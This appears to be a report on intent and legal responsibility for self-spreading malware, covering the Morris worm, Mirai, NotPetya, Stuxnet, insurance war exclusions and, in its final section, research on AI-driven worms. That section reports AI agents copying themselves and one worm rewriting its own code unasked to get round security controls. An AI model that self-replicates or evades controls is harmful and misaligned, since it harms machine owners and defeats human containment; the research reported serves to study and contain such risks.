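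"Should have known" is a weaker finding than "knew". To show that Morris was reckless in the legal sense, the commission would have needed evidence that he had seen the danger, not just that someone with his training should have seen it. The comments in his code might have helped show this. Spafford took them as a possible sign of something sinister, but the commission did not find that Morris had intended even to clog the internet.

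It also rejected the idea that Morris had released the worm to expose poor security. It called the public attention to security an "accidental byproduct" and said he might have had no clear purpose.

Morris testified at his trial in January 1990 that he had wanted to see whether he could write a program that would "spread as widely as possible", as a harmless exercise. He had collected passwords from several universities and decoded them without permission to help it spread. He had also tried to limit its growth, keep it from damaging files and make it hard to remove.

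After releasing the worm, Robert Morris went out to dinner. When he returned about three hours later, Cornell's computer was responding slowly, and he realised that something had gone wrong. He considered sending a second worm to find and stop the first but decided against it because the first had behaved so unpredictably.

Morris told the jury he had expected the worm to duplicate itself a few times a day, or every few hours. The physics machine at Chicago logged about 30 infection attempts an hour, so if his testimony was true, his estimate was far too low.

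According to eWeek, court documents confirm Spafford's guess that Morris added the one-in-seven exception to defeat decoys. Morris therefore can't have overlooked the problem of duplicates altogether.

According to a UPI news report that Templeton (1990) reposted, Morris's classmate Dawson Dean testified that Morris showed him a list of more than 400 decoded passwords on 28 October 1988, five days before the release. Dean said Morris then demonstrated that he could get into an MIT computer without being recorded as logged in. Morris told him he had decoded the passwords "basically to see if it was possible to do".

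This fits the curiosity Morris later described to the jury, and he made the remark before there was an outbreak to explain. But he was talking about the passwords, not how fast a worm would copy itself. The Cornell commission also found an email of 26 October in which Graham asked Morris for news of "the brilliant project". The commission could not reach Graham to ask what he meant. The message suggests that Graham knew Morris was working on something, but it does not show what either of them expected it to do.

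### How Anna-senpai became Paras Jha

Mirai's author left many more messages, but under false names. In January 2017 the journalist Brian Krebs identified Anna-senpai, who had published Mirai's code, as Paras Jha, a 20-year-old student at Rutgers University in New Jersey.

KrebsOnSecurity (2017) explains how he got there. Krebs started with Qbot, an older program for building botnets from household devices. Several sources told him that its main author was Josiah White, who admitted to Krebs that he had written the part that spread it. White worked at ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against denial-of-service attacks to people who ran servers for the computer game Minecraft. The company's only other employee was its president, Jha. Krebs then found several links between Jha and Anna-senpai:

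- **Skills.** Anna-senpai had listed six programming languages on a criminal forum, and all six appeared on Jha's LinkedIn page.
- **Taste in television.** Anna-senpai said he had named Mirai after the animated series *Mirai Nikki*. An account under Jha's usual screen name listed it among the nine series its owner had watched.
- **University.** Anna-senpai's email address was linked to a Facebook account whose owner claimed to have started at Rutgers in 2015.
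- **Code.** An acquaintance in the Minecraft business thought parts of Mirai looked like code that Jha had posted publicly.
- **Web registration.** Anna-senpai published Mirai on a domain registered through a tiny company that had handled fewer than 36 others in three years. A former colleague of Jha's said only five people knew the company existed, including Jha, White and himself.

The clues about skills, television and university are each weak on their own. Many programmers know those six languages, and Krebs overstated the match when he called the two sets of skills exactly the same, because Jha also listed C++. But few people would have fitted all the clues. The registration clue rules out the most people, but the former colleague who supplied it was one of the five possible suspects and had a reason to blame someone else. The colleague also said that he asked Jha whether he had leaked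 the code, and that Jha smiled and said yes.

The day after Krebs published, Jha denied writing Mirai or attacking Rutgers, whose network someone had repeatedly knocked offline. He acknowledged that an FBI agent investigating Mirai had already contacted him. Krebs wrote in reply to a reader that federal investigators seemed to have been well ahead of him.

On 8 December 2017 Jha, White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in federal court to writing Mirai's code, as PBS's *Massive 2016 Botnet Attack Traced to Video Game Grudges* reports. Jha also pleaded guilty to the attacks on Rutgers, so both of his denials to Krebs were false.

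The three wanted an advantage in the business of running Minecraft servers. A large server could earn its owner over $50,000 a month, and players who kept losing their connection would move to a competitor. According to *How Dorm Room Minecraft Scam Crippled* (2017), prosecutors accepted that the three had not originally intended to bring down the internet. Prosecutors usually have little reason to understate what defendants intended, so their view is stronger evidence than the defendants' own claim would be.

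Messages Anna-senpai sent before his arrest also support a commercial motive. On 12 July 2016, almost three weeks before Mirai's first large wave of infections, he applied to join a hacking group and wrote that he liked to use his knowledge of programming "for personal gain". On 28 September he told Robert Coelho, whose company protected Minecraft servers, that a competitor was paying him to attack Hypixel, the most popular Minecraft server. He was attacking it for 45 seconds every 20 minutes, just long enough to disconnect the players. Hypixel confirmed to Krebs that it had been under a massive Mirai attack at the time.

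In the same chat, Anna-senpai blamed a client for the September attack on Krebs's website. He said the client had used a rented part of the botnet while Anna-senpai was away, and was angry about the arrest of a man whose attack service Krebs had exposed. Jha later admitted renting out the botnet, which makes the story possible but doesn't show that a client ordered this attack.

Jha had also probably told a similar story before. Someone who claimed responsibility for the Rutgers attacks, almost certainly Jha given his guilty plea, told a blogger that a client who hated the university was paying $500 an hour for them. But a former colleague remembered Jha laughing about the attacks and boasting that he would get a member of the university's security staff fired. Either client may have existed, but Jha's word alone is poor evidence of that.

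### The attacks on Dyn and Deutsche Telekom

The guilty pleas established who had written Mirai, but other people carried out some of the most damaging attacks with it. The attack on Dyn on 21 October 2016 cut many internet users off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. It was so large that some people assumed a government was responsible. WIRED's *The Mirai Confessions* reports that Scott Shapiro, a Yale law professor, wondered whether it was a rehearsal for an attack on the presidential election and decided it had to be the Russians.

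Prosecutors instead traced the attack to a small group trying to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. One of them, who was a minor at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty in December 2020. Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the target three years earlier from the orders sent to the botnet, and Cloudflare had described the famous websites as collateral damage in a war between gamers. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on a defendant's account of his intentions.

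A month after the Dyn attack, about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their internet connections. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker who sold his services online, was running a version of Mirai that exploited a flaw in home routers. Its attempts to infect Deutsche Telekom's routers knocked them offline, though this time nobody had ordered the botnet to attack the company.

Police later arrested Kaye at Luton airport, and he pleaded guilty in a German court in July 2017. He told the court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and add them to a botnet for denial-of-service attacks, and that he had never meant the routers to stop working.

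Kaye had an obvious reason to say this, but the claim also fits his business, because a router that has lost its connection can't take part in an attack, and an outage on this scale was bound to attract the police. He also admitted that he planned to use other people's routers to attack third parties, which was itself incriminating.

His statement about his aim is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that he took any care to avoid an outage, such as testing the exploit on a few routers of the same model before releasing it on the internet. He could have wanted the routers to keep working and still been willing to risk breaking them.

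### When to believe that harm was accidental

People facing punishment have a reason to call the harm accidental, so the best evidence for that claim comes from before they knew the outcome. In the invented case at the start of this report, Tom released a worm at the freight company that had sacked him, and it reached a dental clinic. If he had texted a friend the day before to say that the worm couldn't get out of the company's network, the text would be good evidence that he didn't expect it to harm anyone else. The same text would be much weaker evidence if he sent it after the clinic had lost its records.

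The earlier text might also hurt Tom's defence by showing that he had thought about the worm getting out. If the friend had replied that the bookkeeper took her laptop to other jobs, and Tom had released the worm anyway, he would look reckless.

Morris's code, written before the worm spread, is evidence both for and against him. The limit on copies supports his claim that he didn't want to overload anything, while the exception to that limit shows that he knew copies could accumulate.

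Morris called Harvard after he knew the worm was out of control but before anyone had accused him. These calls are better evidence of his intent than his testimony 14 months later, though he could already see that he was in trouble when he made them. In the Los Angeles Times article *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*, a Justice Department attorney pointed out that any steps Morris had taken to halt the worm would make criminal intent harder to prove.

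Morris's anonymous warning was more likely a real attempt to limit the damage without getting caught than an attempt to build a defence, since nobody would have known to give him credit for it. The Cornell commission said he had made only "minimal efforts" to stop the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. Telling someone in authority would probably have worked better than sending a message by a slow, disguised route.

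Morris's explanation of how the worm went wrong has stayed much the same since his friend called the *New York Times*, and the analysts who took the code apart found faults that support it. His purpose is harder to establish. The appeals court accepted that he wanted to demonstrate poor security, but he told the jury that he wanted to see how widely a program could spread. Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris* reports that he said in a 2008 apology that he had been trying to estimate the size of the internet.

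These aims are compatible, because a program that counted computers would also have to reach as many as possible. The worm's failed attempts to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley might have been part of that count. But a motive recalled after 20 years may be inaccurate, and measuring the internet sounds more respectable than breaking into it to see what would happen.

### NotPetya and Stuxnet

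Investigators of NotPetya and Stuxnet had no confession to check, and they suspected governments that could keep their records secret. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide such investigations into technical, operational and strategic questions. The technical questions are about how an intrusion worked. For the operational questions, analysts combine the technical findings with other information to work out the attack's overall design and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. The strategic questions are who was responsible, why they did it and how a government should respond. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution reduces uncertainty at each level and is not a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The political stakes also affect how much effort a government puts in and how much certainty it requires.

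Analysts answered the technical questions about NotPetya within weeks when they traced it to M.E.Doc's update server. ESET's comparison with earlier attacks in Ukraine addressed the operational ones. The American indictment of October 2020 went furthest on who was responsible, because it named six officers of one GRU unit. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it listed what each officer had allegedly done:

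| Officer | Alleged work |
|---|---|
| Yuriy Andrienko | Developed components of NotPetya and of Olympic Destroyer, a program used against the 2018 Winter Olympics |
| Sergey Detistov | Developed components of NotPetya and prepared deceptive emails for attacks on the Olympics |
| Pavel Frolov | Developed components of NotPetya and of KillDisk, a program that wipes disks |
| Petr Pliskin | Developed components of NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer |
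| Anatoliy Kovalev | Developed deceptive emails aimed at various targets, including French politicians |
| Artem Ochichenko | Took part in email attacks on the Olympics' partners and tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network |

ESET had noticed a similarity between NotPetya and KillDisk before the allegation against Frolov. If the same officer worked on both, as alleged, it is even more likely that NotPetya was meant for sabotage rather than extortion.

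The charges provide much less evidence of what the officers intended outside Ukraine. The Justice Department put the losses of three American victims at nearly $1 billion, but that figure doesn't show what the officers expected. Its announcement did not quote any order or message in which they discussed foreign victims. John Demers, then head of the department's national security division, accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented collateral damage". That suggests he thought the attackers were indifferent to the foreign victims, but his judgement is not evidence of what they had planned.

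Prosecutors may have unpublished evidence. Russia has denied involvement and none of the six officers has stood trial, so defence lawyers have had no chance to challenge the case. Even if all the allegations are true, the people who wrote NotPetya's components may not have decided when to release it or which organisations should receive it.

The public case for attributing Stuxnet to the United States and Israel is weaker than the case against Morris, because it rests on journalists' reporting and neither government has admitted responsibility. The case against Morris also began with an anonymous source, but investigators soon had his files and witnesses who would testify under their own names. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Stuxnet.

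The officials who told Sanger that the worm's escape was an accident spoke about two years after it happened. The checks that restricted the sabotage to particular equipment are better evidence of what the attackers wanted, because they wrote those checks before the worm reached anyone else's computers.

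## How courts, governments and insurers judged unplanned harm

Robert Morris told the jury that he had tried to stop his worm from overloading other people's computers, and the code is evidence that he did. The main question in his appeal was whether this mattered legally. Governments and insurers later had to decide a similar question about NotPetya, which did much of its damage to companies its operators may never have thought about.

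### What Morris had to intend

Prosecutors charged Morris under a provision that Congress had added to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. To convict him, they had to show that:

- he had intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorisation, which at the time meant mainly computers used by the government or banks, or computers in different states that were used in the same offence;
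- by doing so, he had altered, damaged or destroyed information, or prevented authorised people from using the computer or its information;
- this had cost other people at least $1,000 within a year.

The worm's costs were easy to show. The Second Circuit noted estimates ranging from $200 to more than $53,000 for each site that had to deal with it. Morris argued that the word "intentionally" in the statute covered the damage as well as the access, which would have required prosecutors to prove also that he had meant to stop people from using their computers.

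The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to access, because a comma separated the words about access from those about damage. The judges didn't think a comma could settle the matter, because courts interpreting other laws had often applied a word like "intentionally" to later phrases regardless of punctuation.

The judges relied more on an earlier version of the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the words about access and again before the words about using, changing or destroying information. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally", but put it only before "accesses". This suggested that Congress no longer required a particular state of mind about the damage.

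Other parts of the Act still had a separate requirement for each step, and the government argued that this showed Congress had left the second one out of this provision on purpose. Morris replied that those parts set two different standards, such as knowingly obtaining secret information and intending that somebody use it against the United States, so Congress had to write both. The judges found this plausible, but it didn't explain why the 1984 version had repeated the same word.

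They also considered why Congress had replaced "knowingly". A Senate committee had worried that the word might cover someone who opened another person's files by mistake. That concern was about access, so it gave no reason to require intent for the damage too.

The committees' descriptions of the provision were better evidence for Morris. The Senate committee said it was for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. The judges dismissed these descriptions as "isolated language". This is probably the weakest part of their reasoning, because both committees were describing the provision in dispute. But a committee may describe the offender it has in mind without listing everyone the law covers, and the change in wording since 1984 is hard to explain if Morris's reading is right.

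Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with an account could send mail to other computers on the network. The court answered that he had exploited a hole in the mail program to get into other computers rather than using it to send mail, and that his worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The judges cited an example from the Senate report, in which a Labor Department employee uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI. Having a login at the Labor Department would not protect that employee.

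The court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991. His sentence remained probation, community service, a fine and the costs of his supervision.

### Whether it was fair to disregard his precautions

The ruling made the worm's limit on copies irrelevant to whether Morris was guilty. The Senate Judiciary Committee defended this approach in *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), its report on a later change to the law. It argued that the deliberate trespass makes the conduct criminal. Otherwise, a hacker could break into any system and do a great deal of damage without committing a crime, as long as nobody could prove the damage was intentional or reckless.

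The committee also pointed out that a break-in can be expensive even if it damages nothing. An intruder might alter a login program to collect passwords, then restore the original. The system would be as it was before, but all its users would need new passwords and someone would have to secure it again.

Morris's plan, too, was likely to cause some loss even if the worm worked perfectly, with one quiet copy on each machine, though he may not have expected computers to crash. Administrators who found the worm would still have had to work out whether it was dangerous. At $200 a site, the lowest estimate in the ruling, five sites would have been enough to reach the $1,000 threshold.

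The main objection to the rule is that it makes guilt depend partly on luck. Suppose two students release identical worms. One lands on a quiet network and costs its victims $900, while the other lands on a busy network and costs its victims $90,000. Only the second student has committed a felony under the 1986 provision.

Criminal law often works this way. A driver who runs a red light usually faces a worse charge if he hits somebody. The reasonable compromise is to let precautions reduce the punishment without excusing the trespass. Morris received no prison time, which fits this approach, though the appeal ruling does not record the trial judge's reasons.

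### How the present law grades the same conduct

In 1996 Congress divided the offence into three grades, which remain in the statute (official text on govinfo). The last column gives the maximum sentences the committee proposed that year for a first offence.

| Provision of 18 U.S.C. 1030 | What the defendant must have done | Maximum in the 1996 bill |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitted a program or command and intentionally caused damage | 5 years |
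| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage, even by accident | 1 year |

Congress later raised the maximum for intentional damage to ten years. It also reworded the lowest grade, which now requires both damage and loss.

Prosecutors would have struggled to convict Morris of intentional damage. The worm carried nothing destructive, and Morris wrote a rule to limit its copies and called friends for help when the rule failed. He wanted the worm to use so little computing time that the machines' owners wouldn't notice, though a prosecutor might say he still intended to take that time from them.

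Reckless damage would have been the hardest charge to decide. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires proof that the defendant recklessly impaired a system or its data. According to the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to prevent duplicate copies of his worm partly because several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it. He therefore knew about the danger when he let one copy in seven ignore his limit on duplicates.

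Morris had a second safeguard. The worm was killed whenever a computer was shut down, which the court found typically happened every week or two. The court accepted that this would have stopped copies from building up if he had estimated the rate of reinfection correctly.

He testified that he expected the worm to duplicate itself a few times a day, which gives a rough idea of that estimate. If he meant that about four new copies a day would arrive at each machine, one in seven would stay, leaving four extra copies after a week and eight after two. Many machines might have survived that. The physics machine at Chicago logged about 30 attempts an hour, or 720 a day. If all had succeeded, about 103 copies would have stayed each day.

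But he might have meant that four duplicates a day would stay. He would then have expected 28 extra copies on each machine after a week, and it is hard to see how he could have thought this harmless. A jury would have needed to know which he meant, though it might have convicted him even on the more favourable reading, because he knew that duplicates could crash a machine and still released a program he couldn't recall onto strangers' computers. He had no good reason to expose them to even a modest risk.

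Morris would almost certainly have been guilty of causing damage after intentional access, which the 1996 bill made a misdemeanour. Prosecutors would have had to prove that he broke in on purpose and that damage and loss followed, but not that he expected either. Morris was convicted of a felony on the same kind of proof. His precautions would count for more today because they would make it harder to convict him of the more serious offences.

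Employees and other authorised users are guilty only if they intend the damage. The committee explained that carelessness, or even recklessness, is not enough for this crime. The older law was more lenient still. In a discussion published by the National Academies Press, Mark Rasch, one of the government's lawyers in the Morris case, considered a hypothetical user who uploads a virus to a public bulletin board. Because anyone could use the board, the user might escape liability even if he meant to destroy all the data on it.

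Authorisation could matter just as much when an AI agent does harm. A company usually gives its agent logins to the systems it will work on, so there may be no initial break-in that would make someone responsible for the harm that followed.

### What governments accused Russia of

Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House did the same within hours. Neither government claimed that Russia had wanted to hit every victim. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets. It says the program's "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread to businesses in Russia and the rest of Europe. The minister, Lord Ahmad, condemned the program's "reckless release", which he said had cost organisations across Europe hundreds of millions of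 pounds.

The White House likewise called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". When asked what these would be, an official declined to "forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

"Indiscriminate" describes the program, and "reckless" describes the decision to release it. Both refer to what the Russian military did before NotPetya reached Maersk or any other foreign company, so both could be accurate even if nobody in Moscow wanted to harm those companies. In effect, the governments held Russia responsible for harm outside Ukraine because it had deliberately attacked Ukraine with a program that could easily hit others. This reasoning is close to the American offence of reckless damage, although a government announcement doesn't have to meet a court's standard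 of proof.

Accusing a state also let Britain and the United States avoid some difficult questions about individuals. If the officers who wrote NotPetya knew that it could spread abroad, but the commander who ordered its release did not, it might be hard to convict the commander of recklessness. The two governments could still blame Russia, because all of them would have been acting for the Russian military. American prosecutors took on the harder task of accusing named officers in the October 2020 indictment.

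The announcements gave little evidence for either charge. In *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported signs of a high level of planning and research, but didn't describe them. Careful research makes recklessness more plausible, because it would have put the attackers in a good position to learn that foreign companies used M.E.Doc.

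"Indiscriminate" is only partly accurate, because NotPetya kept to connected networks, though it had no known check to spare computers outside Ukraine.

The Russian embassy in London said the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). This is a fair criticism of the British announcement, which stated a judgement without the evidence behind it. But the embassy ignored technical findings security companies had already published, including ESET's link between NotPetya and earlier attacks on Ukraine.

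The European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks on 30 July 2020, against six people and three organisations. For NotPetya it listed GRU unit 74455, also called the Main Centre for Special Technologies. The listing froze any assets the unit had in the EU and banned people there from giving it money. The Council of the European Union justified the listing in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) by saying that the unit was responsible for NotPetya, which cut companies in Europe and elsewhere off from their data and caused significant economic loss. In its reasons, the Council did not say whether the unit expected or wanted this.

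The EU sanctioned a North Korean company, Chosun Expo, for giving financial, technical or material support to a series of attacks that included WannaCry. An organisation could therefore be sanctioned for helping with an attack, whether or not it chose the victims.

The EU also avoided formally blaming Russia. *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), distinguishes such sanctions from holding a foreign state responsible. The distinction is slight when the sanctioned unit is part of that state's military, but it let EU governments act against the unit without agreeing to accuse Russia jointly.

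### Merck's claim and the war exclusion

Companies that lost money to NotPetya wanted their insurers to pay. Many policies excluded acts of war, so the insurers had a reason to argue that Russia was responsible. The most important case involved the American drug company Merck, which had M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. The New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) records that NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. The total eventually passed 40,000.

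Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which covered any physical loss or damage, including corrupted data, that they did not specifically exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion of cover after the first $150 million of losses. But they excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

Most of the insurers refused to pay in August 2018, after their consultants, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $700 million.

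These insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike", but argued that the word "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will or a desire to cause harm. A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021, and the appeal court agreed with the judge on 1 May 2023.

The appeal judges started from the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly and insurers must prove that one applies. They held that this exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to ordinary businesses, even if a government was behind the attack.

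The trial judge had also criticised the insurers for keeping wording that had hardly changed in many years. They knew that governments sometimes carried out cyberattacks and could have excluded them explicitly. Because they hadn't, Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

The appeal court found support in older cases about war and insurance. In one, from 1922, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The ships were in the convoy only because of the war, but the 1922 court decided that the collision was not a warlike loss.

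In another case, a flare dropped from an aircraft during the Vietnam War drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon and burned it. The court applied the exclusion because the flare was part of a military operation, even though nobody meant to burn the plant.

Merck won because the court did not regard the original NotPetya attack as military, not because the malware had reached it by accident. The milk plant's owner was also an unintended victim, and it lost its case.

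The judges never decided who was behind NotPetya, because their reading of the war exclusion made the answer irrelevant. They also said little about the attackers' aims. One part of the policies covered losses from computer failures only if somebody had directed a malicious act at Merck. If NotPetya reached Merck's offices outside Ukraine by accident, an insurer might have argued that nobody had directed it at the company. The court accepted that the policies covered the losses unless the war exclusion applied, and did not discuss whether the attack was directed at Merck.

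The court's description of the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective" is questionable. The White House and the British government had both blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House had linked it to Russia's part in the "ongoing conflict" in Ukraine. The judges' reasoning was stronger when they asked what a company would have understood the old wording to mean. They declined to say which other cyberattacks might count as hostile or warlike.

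New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but the three remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that they told the court about the settlement just before the hearing was due to start. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The appeal ruling remains in place, but the state's highest court never reviewed it.

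The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. Mondelez claimed more than $100 million after NotPetya damaged 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Zurich refused to pay, arguing that its policy excluded NotPetya as a hostile or warlike action, and Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018. Garrie and Rosen (2019) describe Mondelez's argument that insurers and courts had previously applied such exclusions only to conventional armed conflict.

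Mondelez's policy had a broader exclusion than Merck's. As reproduced in Masters (2022), it also excluded damage that hostile action caused "indirectly", whatever else contributed to it. This wording might have helped Zurich argue that the exclusion applied even though NotPetya reached Mondelez indirectly, but Zurich would still have had to show that the attack was hostile or warlike. No court decided the question, because the companies settled on the day their trial was due to finish (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

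### How insurers changed their wording

The Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model clauses for insurers at Lloyd's of London, published four new exclusions for cyberattacks on 25 November 2021, 11 days before the trial judge ruled for Merck. That ruling can't have prompted them, though the lawsuits might have. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude the most catastrophic state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. According to a bulletin quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022), such attacks' "ability to spread" could cause losses across the whole market at once.

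The most generous of the four clauses is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025). It excludes state cyberattacks that do major harm to a country's security or ability to function, but makes an exception for a "bystanding cyber asset". Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association* (2022) defines this as a computer that the attack affects but that is outside any country suffering such harm.

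Suppose Merck had bought a policy with this clause, and that NotPetya had harmed Ukraine badly enough to trigger it. The insurer could have refused to pay for Merck's server in Ukraine, but would have had to pay for computers in New Jersey unless NotPetya had done similar harm to the United States. The policy would therefore have covered most of the damage that NotPetya's operators may not have planned, based on where the computers were rather than what the operators intended.

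The exception doesn't apply to a cyberattack "carried out in the course of war". If a court had decided that NotPetya was part of a war between Russia and Ukraine, Merck could have lost its cover in New Jersey as well.

To use these clauses, an insurer also has to show that a state was behind the attack. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the main factor is whether the government of the country where the computer is located has blamed another state. For Merck's American computers, that would have meant waiting almost eight months for the White House to do so. In the meantime, the clause lets the insurer rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference about who was responsible.

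A government may also never blame anyone, in which case Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the insurer to prove who was responsible with other evidence. A newer model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) gives official statements less weight. Under it, both sides must consider any objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's accusation.

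### Foreseeable spread and hindsight

Courts and governments held people responsible for victims they hadn't chosen, but only after identifying a deliberate first act. Morris meant to break into other people's computers, and Britain and the United States said the Russian military chose to attack Ukraine.

This is easier to justify for a worm than for most break-ins, because a worm is designed to reach computers that nobody picked individually. In the invented case of Tom and the freight company, Tom had never heard of the dental clinic. But he released a program that he knew would copy itself to any computer it could reach, so he could expect it to hit strangers.

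The decisions differ in how much the offender had to foresee. The Second Circuit did not require Morris to have foreseen any damage. A conviction for reckless damage would have required some foresight. Britain and the United States made a similar accusation when they called NotPetya reckless. The Merck judges did not have to consider what anyone foresaw, because they were interpreting a contract.

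A serious drawback of relying on foreseeability is that courts and governments judge it after the damage has happened. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Cornell's commission already knew that Morris's worm had multiplied uncontrollably when it concluded that he clearly should have known it would. The figure of 30 infection attempts an hour at Chicago, which makes his estimate look so careless, was available only after he had released the worm.

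Hindsight may also be part of why people described NotPetya as indiscriminate. XData had come through the same accounting program a month earlier and stayed small. If NotPetya had stayed as small, fewer people would probably have called its design indiscriminate, even though the code would have been the same.

The lowest grade of the American offence avoids this problem because prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone foresaw the damage. But it relies entirely on the break-in, which strengthens the objection about luck. For the other judgments, the best safeguard is to rely on what the person knew on the day of release. It also helps to separate the kind of harm from its scale, since someone may expect a worm to disrupt a few strangers' computers but not thousands.

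In Morris's case, the copying rule is good evidence from before the release. The evidence about NotPetya is more mixed. WannaCry's rapid spread should have warned the attackers, but XData's small outbreak might have reassured them. It is reasonable to infer that they were reckless, but without their own records, nobody has proved it.

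## Experiments with AI agents that copy themselves

Robert Morris wrote every method his worm used to get into computers, but someone who releases a worm driven by an AI model may not know how it will get in. In most experiments with such programs, researchers ordered AI agents to copy themselves. In an August 2026 experiment, however, agents wrote self-replicating programs that nobody had asked for.

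### Fixed methods and chosen ones

An ordinary worm repeats choices its author made before releasing it, such as Mirai's fixed list of passwords. A worm driven by an AI model has a goal and some tools, and the model examines each machine before choosing how to attack it.

Suppose Vera's disk-wiping worm, which Tom released at the freight company, could exploit only two software flaws. A captured copy would show that it had entered the dental clinic through one of them, and that Vera had meant it to use both. If the worm relied on an AI model to break in, the copy would show what Vera had asked for but not how the worm got into the clinic, and Vera might not know either. To find out, investigators would need a record of what the model did on the clinic's computer.

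Investigators couldn't count on reproducing an AI worm's attack by running the worm again. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) set each of 32 AI systems the same self-copying task ten times and found almost no identical runs, even by the same system. The researchers who reconstructed the Witty worm's spread had an easier job because its random number generator followed a fixed rule, so they could calculate its output.

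On the other hand, a captured AI worm might reveal more about its author's aims, because the instructions to its language model, called a prompt, are written in ordinary words. Captured copies of Morris's worm lacked the comments he wrote in his code, but an AI worm needs a usable prompt wherever it runs. An author could still scramble the prompt or keep it on a server.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) described a complete worm of this kind in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model was small enough for a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. If a newly infected machine had a GPU, the worm installed the model there. If not, the new copy sent its prompts to another infected machine that had a GPU.

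People still decided much of the worm's behaviour in advance. The team's software took it through a series of phases, from searching the network to installing a new copy, and checked that each phase had succeeded before letting it start the next. The software also made the model drop an approach that kept failing. Within those limits, the model chose which weakness to attack and what to do at each step.

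Guan and colleagues wanted the worm to take over as many machines as possible with no human help after its release. In each phase, the software gave the model a goal and matching instructions, and encouraged it to write short programs. They did not tell the worm to hide its activity or to improve its own code. They kept the code and the full instructions private to avoid helping criminals.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers and devices. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 per cent). The paper gives the first figure as 73.8 per cent, but that seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified, not of the 33 machines. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

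The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This could matter in court. If somebody released such a worm in March and it exploited a flaw announced in May, they couldn't have picked that flaw. But they would still have released a program designed to find new ways into computers, so it would be hard to call the infection an accident.

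Guan and colleagues also found that the worm sometimes rewrote its own code without being asked, after it had failed to break in or copy itself. In some cases it did this to get round security controls on the machine. The team had to put the barriers that contained the experiment outside any machine the worm could take over. The worm was still pursuing the team's goal when it rewrote its code, so the rewriting is evidence of an unexpected method, not an unexpected aim.

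### Copying to order

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) published the prompts for a similar experiment at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI. The researchers told an agent to break into a named server, obtain its login details and start a second agent, which would install a working copy of the model and its supporting software on that server. They also told the first agent not to stop until the second was running.

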